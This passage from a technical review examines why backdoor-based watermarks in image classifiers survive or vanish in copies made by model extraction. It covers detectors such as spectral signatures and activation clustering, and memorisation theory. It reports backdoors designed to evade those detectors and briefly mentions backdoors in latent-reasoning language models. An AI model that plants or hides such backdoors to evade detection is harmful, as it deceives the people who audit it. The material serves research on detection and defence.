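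The theorem is correct, but it is weaker than the conclusion Hu and colleagues draw from it. If we change the construction so that the scores inside $A$ point to the owner's label, the task information is still at its maximum and the watermark is perfect. Disjoint supports therefore allow a task-optimal model to have either no watermark or a perfect one, and the proof gives no reason to expect one over the other. The value of $t$ in Jia and colleagues' three-neuron network is free in the same way.

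Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that, with disjoint supports, a model learns isolated "outlier neurons" that are easy to remove. The proposition does not involve neurons or training. They also suggest that these features carry almost no information about the main task. The next-digit backdoor in *BadNets* is a counterexample, because it depends on recognising the original digit. In the abstract of the first version, posted in September 2024 as *On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarking*, they called such triggers inherently vulnerable to white-box adversaries, meaning people who have the model's parameters. In the revised paper, they drop that restriction and argue that many existing methods must fail against erasure attacks.

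The proof also applies to far too many triggers. It requires only a set $A$ that has probability zero under the task distribution $P$. If $P$ is continuous, any fixed set of 100 photographs qualifies, including 100 pictures of ordinary trucks that the owner has relabelled "frog". Digital images are discrete, but the problem remains in practice because a copier who takes new photographs will never reproduce one of those pictures pixel for pixel. The exception is a scheme like DAWN, which takes its triggers from the copier's own queries.

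The proposition also covers upside-down trucks, provided that ordinary data contain none. Yet Hu and colleagues build their own scheme on rotated training images, and in their tests its watermark survives nearly every attempt at removal. Something other than disjoint supports must therefore separate the watermarks that survive from those that disappear.

A result from Jia and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used handwritten digits as triggers for a clothing classifier, so the supports of the trigger and task distributions were almost completely disjoint. With ordinary training, extracted copies gave the owner's label to about 6% of the triggers, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. With training that pulls the representations of triggers and task images together, the figure rose to about 25%, though results varied a lot between runs. The change in training left the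 input distributions as disjoint as before.

Mutual information is also an imperfect stand-in for the watermark success rate. If all triggers share one label, $Y_w$ is constant and $H(Y_w)=0$, so $I(S(X_w);Y_w)$ is zero even for a model that gives every trigger the label the owner chose. If the triggers are 100 individually labelled pictures, the mutual information can be at its maximum even for an unmarked network that matches the labels only by chance. Such a network will usually give each picture a slightly different list of scores, so someone with the owner's list could identify each picture from its scores and look up its label. Mutual information measures what the best possible decoder could recover, and a decoder fitted to a model's outputs could find a "watermark" in almost any model. Hu and colleagues avoid this in practice by fixing their decoder in advance with a secret key.

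### A copy with the smallest weights

To explain why a watermark disappears, we have to specify how the copier chooses among models that fit the queries equally well. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this for a linear model $y=\theta x$, where $\theta$ is a matrix of weights. They prove that if the outputs for all of the copier's queries are orthogonal to the outputs for another set of inputs, such as the triggers, then the weights inferred from the queries cannot reproduce those other outputs.

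The proof computes the copy's weights with a pseudoinverse, which selects the smallest weights (those with minimum norm) that fit. The copy's output on any input is then a weighted sum of the query outputs. If every query output is orthogonal to a trigger's output, the copy's output is too, so it cannot equal the trigger's output unless that output is zero.

Without the minimum-norm rule, the theorem would be false, because the original $\theta$ also fits all the queries and reproduces the triggers perfectly. The condition on outputs is also hard to meet in a classifier. If a network confidently classifies an abstract picture as a truck, its output is nearly the same as for an ordinary truck, so the two outputs are almost parallel.

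Orthogonal inputs are more useful for explaining watermark loss. The minimum-norm copy has weights $\hat\theta=\theta\,\Pi$, where $\Pi$ projects an input onto the span of the queries, the set of all their weighted sums. For a trigger $x_w$ the copy's output is

$$\hat\theta x_w=\theta\,\Pi x_w$$

If the trigger is orthogonal to every query, $\Pi x_w$ is zero, so the copy outputs zero. Otherwise, the copy's output on the trigger equals the original's output on the part of the trigger that lies in the span of the queries.

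Suppose the original model takes two-dimensional inputs, scores each one as $x_1-3x_2$, and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. All ordinary inputs lie on the first axis, and the owner marks an input by adding $(0,1)$. The ordinary input $(1,0)$ has a score of 1, while its marked version $(1,1)$ has a score of −2, so the mark changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

A copier sends $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and receives scores of 1 and 2. A copy with weights $(1,b)$ fits both scores for any $b$, so the second weight is undetermined. The norm of the weights, $\sqrt{1+b^2}$, is smallest at $b=0$. The minimum-norm copy therefore gives the mark on its own, $(0,1)$, a score of 0, whereas the original gives it −3. The copy gives the marked input $(1,1)$ a score of 1 and answers "yes".

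The watermark disappears even though the marked input is not orthogonal to the queries (their cosine similarity is about 0.71). Because part of the trigger resembles ordinary data, the copy gives it the ordinary answer instead of the one the owner needs. Similarly, a digit with a white square resembles the unmarked digit, which makes a copy more likely to classify it correctly.

Now suppose that the queries stray slightly from the axis, to $(1,\,0.01)$ and $(1,\,-0.01)$. The trigger $(1,1)$ is still far outside their support. The original's scores are 0.97 and 1.03, a difference of −0.06 across a gap of 0.02, which gives the second weight as −3. A copy that fits both answers exactly inherits the watermark in full. Whether a real copier would get that far depends on the precision of the answers and the length of training:

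| Queries and training | Copy's weights | Score for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| On the axis, minimum norm | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Slightly off the axis, exact fit | (1, −3) | −2 |
| Slightly off the axis, scores rounded to one decimal place | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Slightly off the axis, training stopped early | (1, −0.003) | 0.997 |

The last row assumes gradient descent on the squared error, with both weights starting at zero. Each weight then learns at a rate proportional to the average square of its input, which is 1 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. By the time the first weight is within 0.005% of its target, the second has moved only about 0.1% of the way to its own. Labels alone would provide even less information than rounded scores, since the original model's output is "yes" for both queries.

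### The smallest similarity over layers

In a network with hidden layers, similarity between raw inputs is a poor guide, because each layer can bring images together or push them apart. Xiao and colleagues therefore define entanglement layer by layer. In their experiments they average the representations of the triggers and of the task inputs at each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the two averages, and take the smallest absolute value:

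$$\mathcal{RE}=\min_{l}\left|\cos\big(\bar h_l(X_w),\,\bar h_l(X)\big)\right|$$

Here $\bar h_l$ is the average at layer $l$. A network with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 at three layers scores 0.2, the minimum. The reasoning, by analogy with the linear theorem, is that orthogonality at any one layer is enough to prevent the trigger response from transferring. The general definition also takes the minimum over different ways of summarising each group.

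ReLU neurons never have negative outputs, so at a ReLU layer the averages can be orthogonal only if no neuron is ever active for both groups. A similarity score of exactly 0 there would therefore amount to claim 4 for that layer. A score of 1 is possible even when the two groups have different representations. Suppose half the triggers have the representation $(2,0)$ and half have $(0,2)$, so that their average is $(1,1)$. If all the task inputs are at $(1,1)$, the score is 1, although every trigger is at 45 degrees to every task input.

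Across three watermarking schemes and four backdoor attacks, Xiao and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the entanglement measure and the watermark success rate in extracted copies. For backdoor-type triggers, the success rate fell sharply once the measure dropped below 0.3. The kind of trigger mattered less than its entanglement. Even a sticker on the image, which may well have disjoint support, transferred to copies when its entanglement was high enough.

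Xiao and colleagues introduce the measure on the assumption that queries follow the task distribution, but their copiers also sent unrelated photographs from ImageNet, which complicates the result. For CIFAR-10, the copier had 2,500 training images (5% of the set) and a budget of 25,000 queries. Unless images were sent more than once, at least nine queries in ten came from ImageNet. As in the two-dimensional case, a few directions outside the task may be enough to reveal part of the trigger response. What a copy learns depends on the distribution of the queries, which need not be the task distribution.

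One of the paper's ablations also shows that a watermark can survive in copies despite low entanglement. The triggers were photographs from ten classes that appear in neither the task nor the queries, all with one shared label. When the model was trained to keep the triggers close to one another, but not close to the task, entanglement was only 0.04, yet copies still gave the owner's label to 68.67% of the triggers. A version with neither kind of extra training had higher entanglement, 0.19, but a lower success rate, 57.33%. Photographs of different things share edges, colours and textures, so a copy may learn to recognise the triggers from queries that look nothing like them overall. The entanglement measure could easily miss these shared features because it compares two averages.

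### What the learner has to add

For networks in general, the effect of one query on a trigger depends on gradients. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a single score and $e$ the derivative of the loss with respect to that score for the query $x_q$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the query changes the trigger's score by approximately

$$-\eta\, e\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_q)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_w)$$

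In a linear model, training on one input doesn't change the output for another if the two are orthogonal. In a deeper network, two inputs from disjoint supports can have very similar gradients, so that training on one changes the output for the other. In a second theorem, Xiao and colleagues argue that high entanglement in fully connected networks implies a large overlap between the gradients of triggers and task inputs.

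Overlap alone does not preserve a watermark, because the queries might move the copy's answer on the trigger towards the owner's label or away from it. When the supports are disjoint, the queries do not constrain the copy's answers on the triggers. Those answers then depend on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Claim 5 follows from claim 1 only if this bias leads the copy to an answer that does not depend on the owner's choice. A preference for small weights does this in the linear case when the queries stay on the axis, but starting from the original's parameters does not, as the three-neuron example showed.

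The same bias can affect an abstract picture and a relabelled truck quite differently. If the queries provide little information about the abstract picture, a copy should match its random label about as often as chance. The queries provide a great deal of information about the truck, so a copy will usually classify it correctly. If the copy recognises 94% of such trucks, it can label at most 6% of them as frogs, which is less than chance.

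## Whether trigger inputs form a separate cluster inside the network

Xiao and colleagues' entanglement measure uses averages, so it doesn't show how individual inputs are arranged. A more direct test is to take all the training images with one label and check whether those with triggers form a separate group. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call the assumption that they will "latent separability" in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Under this assumption, trigger inputs and clean inputs with the same label should form two clusters in the network's representations, while a class without triggers should form only one.

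Most of the evidence comes from work on detecting marked and mislabelled images that an attacker has added to a training set. Nearly all of these attacks use pattern triggers with one shared label, so the results apply fairly directly to watermarks like Zhang and colleagues' content watermark, and much less directly to watermarks that use abstract pictures with random labels.

### Scoring images along one direction

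Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For each label, they take the representation $R(x_i)$ of every image, subtract the mean $\bar R$ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector $v$ of this matrix is the direction in which the class varies most. An image's outlier score is its squared projection on that direction:

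$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

They then remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of triggers they expect, and retrain the network from scratch.

Suppose the class "bird" contains eight ordinary birds and two marked planes, and each image's representation has two dimensions. The mean of the ten points below is $(1,0)$. After centring, the squared horizontal coordinates sum to 44, the squared vertical coordinates sum to 4, and the cross terms sum to zero, so the direction of greatest variance is $v=(1,0)$.

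| Images | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two birds | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Two birds | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Four birds, two at each point | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Two marked planes | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The planes get the highest scores because they create most of the horizontal variance themselves. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class consists of triggers and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two group means, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$. Here that is $0.2\times0.8\times25=4$, out of a total of 4.4. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, with few errors, whenever

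$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. In the example $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, so the condition requires 15, and $\|\Delta\|^2$ is 25.

The method can still miss a clearly separate group. If we move the four birds to $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$, the vertical sum rises to 64 and $v$ becomes vertical. The planes now score 0, even though their horizontal coordinate still distinguishes them from every bird.

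On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each marked with a trigger (a single coloured pixel or a small X or L), to a class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 runs they highlight, one round of removal caught every marked image. The worst run left 57 of 250 and had the weakest backdoor, which worked on 74% of marked test images, compared with at least 92% in each of those nine runs. Networks that had learned the trigger better seem to have separated the marked images more clearly.

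The same method found no usable signal in the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label so well. If so, claim 1 cannot fully explain the separation, since the network creates much of it during training.

### Splitting a class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for the two groups directly. They take the last hidden layer's outputs for all images the network assigns to one class, compress each image's outputs to ten numbers, and run k-means with two clusters. K-means places two centres so that the images lie as close as possible to the nearer one.

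K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues need a second step to decide whether either one consists of triggers. In the version they found most reliable, they train a new network without one of the clusters and then use it to classify the images left out. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they already had, while it mostly gives marked images the label of the class they came from.

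For MNIST, Chen and colleagues used a small corner pattern and the next-digit rule from *BadNets*. With 10% of each class marked, clustering the network's activations correctly separated marked from unmarked images 99.97% of the time, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. They also separated every marked example in a set of traffic signs and in a set of film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end.

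The word "outlier" fits marked images less well, because they are outliers within the class whose label they carry but are quite near other task data. In one test, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and added marked 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The marked digits formed their own group, but it lay close to the ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. In the other MNIST tests, the retrained networks put at least 90% of the excluded marked digits back in their original class. Abstract pictures used as triggers differ because they have no original class to be near.

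### Backdoors without a clear cluster

Qi and colleagues tested latent separability on six published backdoors for CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images each. To measure it, they used the silhouette score. For a single image, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. Its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average over all images is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Qi and colleagues also ran several detectors, including SPECTRE, a later spectral method that estimates more robustly how a class normally varies.

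All six backdoors produced visible clusters. Qi and colleagues then designed two more by altering only the training data. They wanted the network to use the trigger together with the ordinary content of the image. Both worked, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed within half a percentage point of a clean network's 92.0%.

| | Six published backdoors | First counterexample | Second counterexample |
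|---|---|---|---|
| Marked test images given the chosen label | 89.0–99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Silhouette score | 0.26–0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Triggers removed by spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Triggers removed by activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Triggers removed by SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

The low silhouette scores are not decisive on their own. In one of the traffic-sign classes that Chen and colleagues tested, the score was also low, at 0.09, yet clustering separated the marked signs perfectly. The networks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. SPECTRE's failure is stronger evidence, because the method removed nearly all the triggers of the other six backdoors.

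Even so, some separation remained. When Qi and colleagues fitted the best straight boundary between marked and clean images, the two groups were still distributed differently around it. In VGG-16, another type of network, the original spectral method removed more than half of the marked images. The groups also became much easier to tell apart when the number of mislabelled images rose from 150 to 1,000. Qi and colleagues leave open whether altering the data alone could make the groups indistinguishable. Others had already come closer to that by controlling the training itself, which the owner of a watermarked model can also do.

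Some separation is unavoidable in any backdoor. A classifier's last layer applies a linear rule to the final representation, so if it labels a cat image with the trigger "dog" and the same image without the trigger "cat", the two images must have different representations. But the representation of the triggered image can still lie among those of ordinary dog images. Latent separability is the assumption that it lies apart from them, and the counterexamples show that a backdoor can work largely without this separation.

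*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies backdoors in language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. In every setting, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal states) perfectly separated triggered states from clean ones. This is an easier test than finding two clusters in unlabelled data, because a probe is trained on examples already labelled as triggered or clean.

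### How far the assumption holds now

Researchers have since found weak separation even in backdoors that weren't designed to avoid it. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) varied the labelling rule on CIFAR-10 and mapped the representations at several layers. Images marked with a small patch stood apart in shallow and middle layers, whether each took the label of the next class or a random label. With next-class labels, the separation was weaker in deep layers. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image, combined with next-class labels, produced no evident separation at most layers.

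Chen and colleagues had found almost perfect separation in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network with the same next-class rule, so separation depends on the data and the network as well as the trigger. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) also cautions that clean and marked inputs may differ most before the final layer, so a test of that layer alone could miss the difference.

Training on several tasks at once can also hide the trigger group. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a speech model that transcribes recordings and predicts the speaker's gender, age and emotion. Their trigger, a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second, produced the chosen answer for about 94% of marked recordings in the emotion and gender tasks. However, the marked recordings did not separate directly from the clean ones. The representations grouped first by task, with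 the trigger as a secondary feature.

A detector can also fail for reasons that have little to do with separation. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, reran both 2018 methods with a plain white square as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught 91.6% of the marked images when they made up 1% of the training set and 96.0% when they made up 5%, but at 10% it caught none. The spectral scores ranked a marked image above a clean one only 54.5% of the time, barely above chance. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of marked test images.

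At that rate, marked images made up half of the target class. Tamang's version of activation clustering ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of a class, which probably explains why it caught nothing. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but the squared score may be the reason. When two groups are the same size, the mean lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. If the bird class above had eight marked planes instead of two, every plane would score 6.25, while the birds would score 2.25, 6.25 or 12.25. If ties count as half, a plane would outscore a bird exactly 50% of the time, even though the groups are as far apart as before.

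Activation clustering also raises false alarms. Tamang trained five CIFAR-10 networks on only clean data, and the method flagged 1,731 images in one and 1,499 in another. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that some sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included backdoor samples. Ordinary classes also contain subgroups, such as different kinds of truck.

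*ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few measurements on actual watermarks, in this case watermarks in encoders, which are networks that turn images into representations for other models to use. In two existing schemes, the average cosine similarity between the representations of trigger inputs was 0.99, compared with 0.85 between clean images of the same class, and the triggers formed a tight cluster away from the clean data. But these schemes train the encoder to make trigger representations similar to one another or to a fixed vector, so the cluster is partly a consequence of the design. A third scheme produced no such cluster, yet its watermark was easily lost in further training, which fits poorly with the idea that separation is what makes a watermark fragile.

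### Clusters and memorisation

Jiang and colleagues think overfitting probably causes the tight clusters. A similarity of 0.99 is weak evidence for this, because an encoder that had learned to recognise the shared pattern would also give the triggers nearly identical representations. Networks routinely cluster inputs that share a learned general feature, such as images of dogs, so a cluster doesn't by itself show that the network has memorised each input.

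The networks of Tran and colleagues separated the marked images from the clean ones. Like the networks in *BadNets*, they also gave the chosen label to most marked images not seen in training. The spectral method works best when the triggers all shift the representation the same way. If a network stored each marked image as an isolated exception, there would be no obvious reason for these shifts to match.

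A network can also learn to group inputs foreign to the task as a category. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) reports that when someone adds images of an undeclared category to the training data under the label of a known class, the model learns to treat the new category as a subclass of the known one. The unrelated-image watermark of Zhang and colleagues has the same structure, so a network may well learn its triggers as a category too.

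These methods give little evidence either way about abstract pictures with random labels. A hundred such pictures spread over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would add about ten to each class of 5,000, so $\varepsilon$ is roughly 0.002. The condition of Tran and colleagues would then guarantee detection only if the pictures lay some 55 standard deviations from the rest of the class. They might be detectable at shorter distances, but only if they shifted the representation in a similar direction, which pictures with no pattern in common may not do. The random-label test by Hou and colleagues comes closest to this case, but all of its marked images carried the same patch.

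## What counts as memorising a wrong label

Claim 3 of the outlier account is that a network memorises its triggers and does not learn them as features that generalise. One way to test this is to remove triggers from the training data, train a new network, and check whether it still gives them the owner's labels. The result depends heavily on whether you remove one trigger or all of them.

### Leaving out one trigger

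The usual definition of memorisation comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Suppose a training algorithm $A$ learns from a dataset $S$, and example $i$ is the input $x_i$ with the label $y_i$. If $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same dataset without that example, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

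Here $h$ is a trained network, and the probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the choice of starting parameters. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5, whether or not the label is correct.

The score is high only if the network fits the label and the rest of the data does not predict it. When the owner draws a picture's label at random from ten classes, the rest of the data usually will not predict it. A network that has never seen the pair matches the label one time in ten on average, so if networks trained on the pair always fit the label, the average score is 0.9. Scores for single pictures can differ from this average. If unmarked networks always classify a picture as "frog", its score is 0 when the owner draws "frog" and 1 otherwise.

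Pattern triggers are different. Suppose the owner adds the same white square to 500 photographs of other things and labels them all "bird". If we leave out one of them, the other 499 still teach the network that the square means "bird", so it gives the missing image that label anyway. The figures below are illustrative, for a task with ten classes:

| Example | Chance of its label with all the data | Without this example | Without its whole group | Individual score | Group score |
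|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract picture, one of 100 with random labels | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Photograph of a truck labelled "frog", one of 100 task images with random wrong labels | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Truck with a white square labelled "bird", one of 500 with the same square and label | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, one of 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

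The group score extends the definition from one example to many and measures the average drop when the whole group is missing. For a trigger set, it equals the watermark success rate minus the rate at which unmarked networks match the labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Adi and colleagues, those rates were 100% and 7%, so the group score was 0.93.

A network therefore memorises a pattern trigger only at the group level. It also memorises dogs in this sense, because a network trained without any photographs of dogs would never output "dog". A high group score shows only that the network learned the response from that part of the training data, so it can't support claim 3. The individual score is more useful, and it separates the abstract pictures from the white squares.

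The relabelled truck is an ordinary input, but its score is even higher than the abstract picture's. The rest of the data don't determine the abstract picture's label, whereas thousands of other trucks are evidence against labelling this one "frog". Claim 3 can therefore be true when claim 1 is false.

Poursiami and colleagues repeated each of their triggers many times. Leaving out one copy would change almost nothing, so the test has to leave out every copy of the same picture. The score also depends on how many images are marked. A single photograph with a white square would probably score near 1, and the score must fall towards 0 somewhere between one marked image and 500.

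A high memorisation score doesn't rule out generalisation, either. Feldman assumes that how a learner labels one training example also affects how it labels similar inputs, and shows that this is true of some simple learners. Training on the first marked truck might therefore make the model label a few other marked trucks as birds, even though it labels the first one a bird only because that truck was in the training set.

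### Networks memorise ordinary images too

Feldman introduced the score to explain why accurate networks fit even unusual and mislabelled training images. Natural data contain many rare kinds of example, such as an uncommon bird photographed from an unusual angle. When a dataset has only one example of a kind, the data don't show whether that kind will appear again. Memorising its label helps if it does and does little harm otherwise.

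In one calculation, Feldman assumes a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them is about seven percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on real images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. Measuring every score directly would have taken millions of training runs. For CIFAR-100 they trained 4,000 networks, so each image was in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200.

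Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, 18,099 scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Removing those images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of images chosen at random. The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

Some memorised images helped the model classify just one or two test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 that matched a memorised training image with a test image it helped. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72% to 45%. Some of the pairs were near-duplicates, so the effect looks larger than it would for images that only resemble each other.

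None of these experiments included triggers, but the theory fits some kinds of trigger well. An abstract picture is like the only example of a kind that will never appear again, and a network that readily memorises rare birds will memorise it too. A relabelled truck fits less well, because the network can learn the correct label from the other trucks. Feldman notes that memorising such a label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

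If a network's predictions on roughly a third of ordinary ImageNet images depend noticeably on having seen those images in training, memorisation does not distinguish triggers from ordinary images. A copy trained on other images would probably lose some of the original's predictions on rare ordinary images for much the same reason that it loses those on triggers.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions whether typical datasets resemble the settings in which theorists have shown memorisation to be necessary. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare examples can help a model deal with new combinations of rare features. If so, claim 3's contrast between memorising and generalising is even weaker.

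### Overfitting needs fresh triggers

Jia and colleagues write that a watermarked model overfits to its triggers. Overfitting usually means a large gap between performance on training data and on new data, which is how *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the word. For a trigger set $T$, and a distribution $Q$ of new triggers with the owner's labels, the gap is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\in T}[h(x)=y]-\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[h(x)=y]$$

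For a pattern trigger, the owner can measure overfitting by comparing the trigger's success rate on the training images with its success rate on newly marked images. The MNIST networks of Gu and colleagues gave the chosen label to more than 99% of newly marked images. Success on the training images cannot exceed 100%, so the gap was under one percentage point, which is very little overfitting for a set of wrong labels.

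The gap can be larger. Qi and colleagues designed several backdoors to avoid forming a cluster, and one of them worked on only 76.5% of marked test images, so the gap could be as large as 23.5 points. The result also depends on what counts as a fresh trigger. A network may respond to the same square on a new photograph but not to a square in another corner.

When triggers are labelled individually, no rule determines the labels of new ones. If the owner picks each label at random from ten classes, any network will match about 10% of the labels on new triggers, so a network that fits all its training triggers will be about 90 percentage points more accurate on those than on new ones. This gap would be the same whatever the network had learned about abstract pictures. Saying that the network overfits the triggers therefore adds nothing to saying that it fits them and that their labels are random.

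Feldman proves that when examples are drawn independently from one distribution, the average memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a negligible difference in the size of the training set. In the table above, both are about 0.9 for the abstract pictures and close to 0 for the white squares. The group score is not related to overfitting in this way.

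Other measures of memorisation can give different results. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Becker, Konrad and colleagues gave every training image a second, random label. An extra output layer learned to predict this label from the network's representation, while the network learned only the correct labels. On ImageNet, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels, so the representation distinguished individual images well enough for a single layer to match most of them to arbitrary labels.

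Becker and colleagues then penalised the network for making the random labels predictable, which could push the extra layer's accuracy down to chance. With the best penalty setting, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it fell while training accuracy stayed the same, so the gap between the two widened. By Feldman's result, the average memorisation score should then have risen. Yet the extra layer predicted the random labels less accurately, so whether a network "memorises more" can depend on the measure used.

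### Room for arbitrary labels

Claim 2, about surplus capacity, has better support. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still fitted every training image, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about chance. Another network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels on ImageNet. The networks could also fit images of pure noise.

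The same paper proves that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ parameters can give any labels to any $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 100 triggers, that comes to

$$2\times50{,}100+3{,}072=103{,}272$$

parameters. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, but the experiments suggest that ordinary training finds them easily. Against a capacity of this size, 100 arbitrary labels are a very small demand.

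Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a definition of spare capacity that takes the task into account. Suppose a learner must choose from a family of two-class classifiers, one of which, $h^*$, performs the task perfectly. The learner can memorise $k$ sets of inputs on top of the task if there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $h$ in the family satisfies

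$$h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)=h^*(x)]=1$$

where $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorisation capacity is the largest such $k$.

For a simple case, suppose each input has three numbers, and ordinary inputs have the form $(x_1,0,0)$ with $x_1$ between −1 and 1. The task is to give the sign of $x_1$. The owner has two marks, one of which changes the second number to 1 and the other the third. A linear classifier with the score

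$$x_1+b\,x_2+c\,x_3$$

answers every ordinary input correctly, whatever $b$ and $c$ are. If $b=2$, the score of any input with the first mark is at least 1, so the answer is always positive. If $b=-2$, it is always negative. The number $c$ controls the second mark in the same way. All four combinations of labels are possible, so the capacity is at least 2. In general, when ordinary data occupy $s$ of $d$ dimensions, Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d-s$, provided that the data are bounded and keep some distance from the boundary between the classes.

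Manoj and Blum prove that a learner that minimises its errors on the training data can be given a backdoor meeting their conditions exactly when its capacity for the available marks is at least 1. A learner with capacity $k$ can carry $k$ such backdoors at once. A linear classifier has zero capacity if its ordinary inputs fill a region in every direction, because any movement of the boundary changes how it classifies some of them.

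This makes claim 2 exact, but "memorisation capacity" gives little support to claim 3, despite its name. Each unit of capacity in the example corresponds to one rule that covers every input with a particular mark, so the individual memorisation score of a marked input is close to zero. Manoj and Blum distinguish their notion from the one that Feldman and Zhang study.

Another example is closer to memorising single inputs. Ordinary inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer changes once in that range. If the learner can use classifiers whose answer changes up to five times, it has four changes to spare. It can use them to reverse its answer at two isolated points, with one change on each side of each point. Both points are still ordinary inputs, as a relabelled truck is, so the learner can use spare capacity inside the task distribution too.

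### Exceptions alongside a rule

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows how a learner can store such exceptions without losing the rule. In its model, each input consists of $d$ random numbers. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the "facts", have random labels and are not marked as facts in the learner's data.

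In this model, generalisation error is how often the learner breaks the rule on new inputs, and memorisation error is how often it gets the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues point out that the learner cannot distinguish the facts from label noise. The only difference is that someone has kept a list of the facts and will check the learner's answers, as with a watermark that uses random labels. If the facts were triggers, the memorisation error would be one minus the watermark success rate.

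A linear classifier cannot do well on both measures. Kernel methods can. They answer a new input by adding up its similarities to all the training inputs, each with its own weight. In this model, one can represent the similarity by

$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is close to 0 for two unrelated inputs and 1 for an input and itself. With 10,000 dimensions, $\rho$ is typically about 0.01 for unrelated inputs, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. The first term combines many weak similarities into the rule. The second is negligible except when a training input comes back, so it can change the answer there while barely affecting the answers elsewhere.

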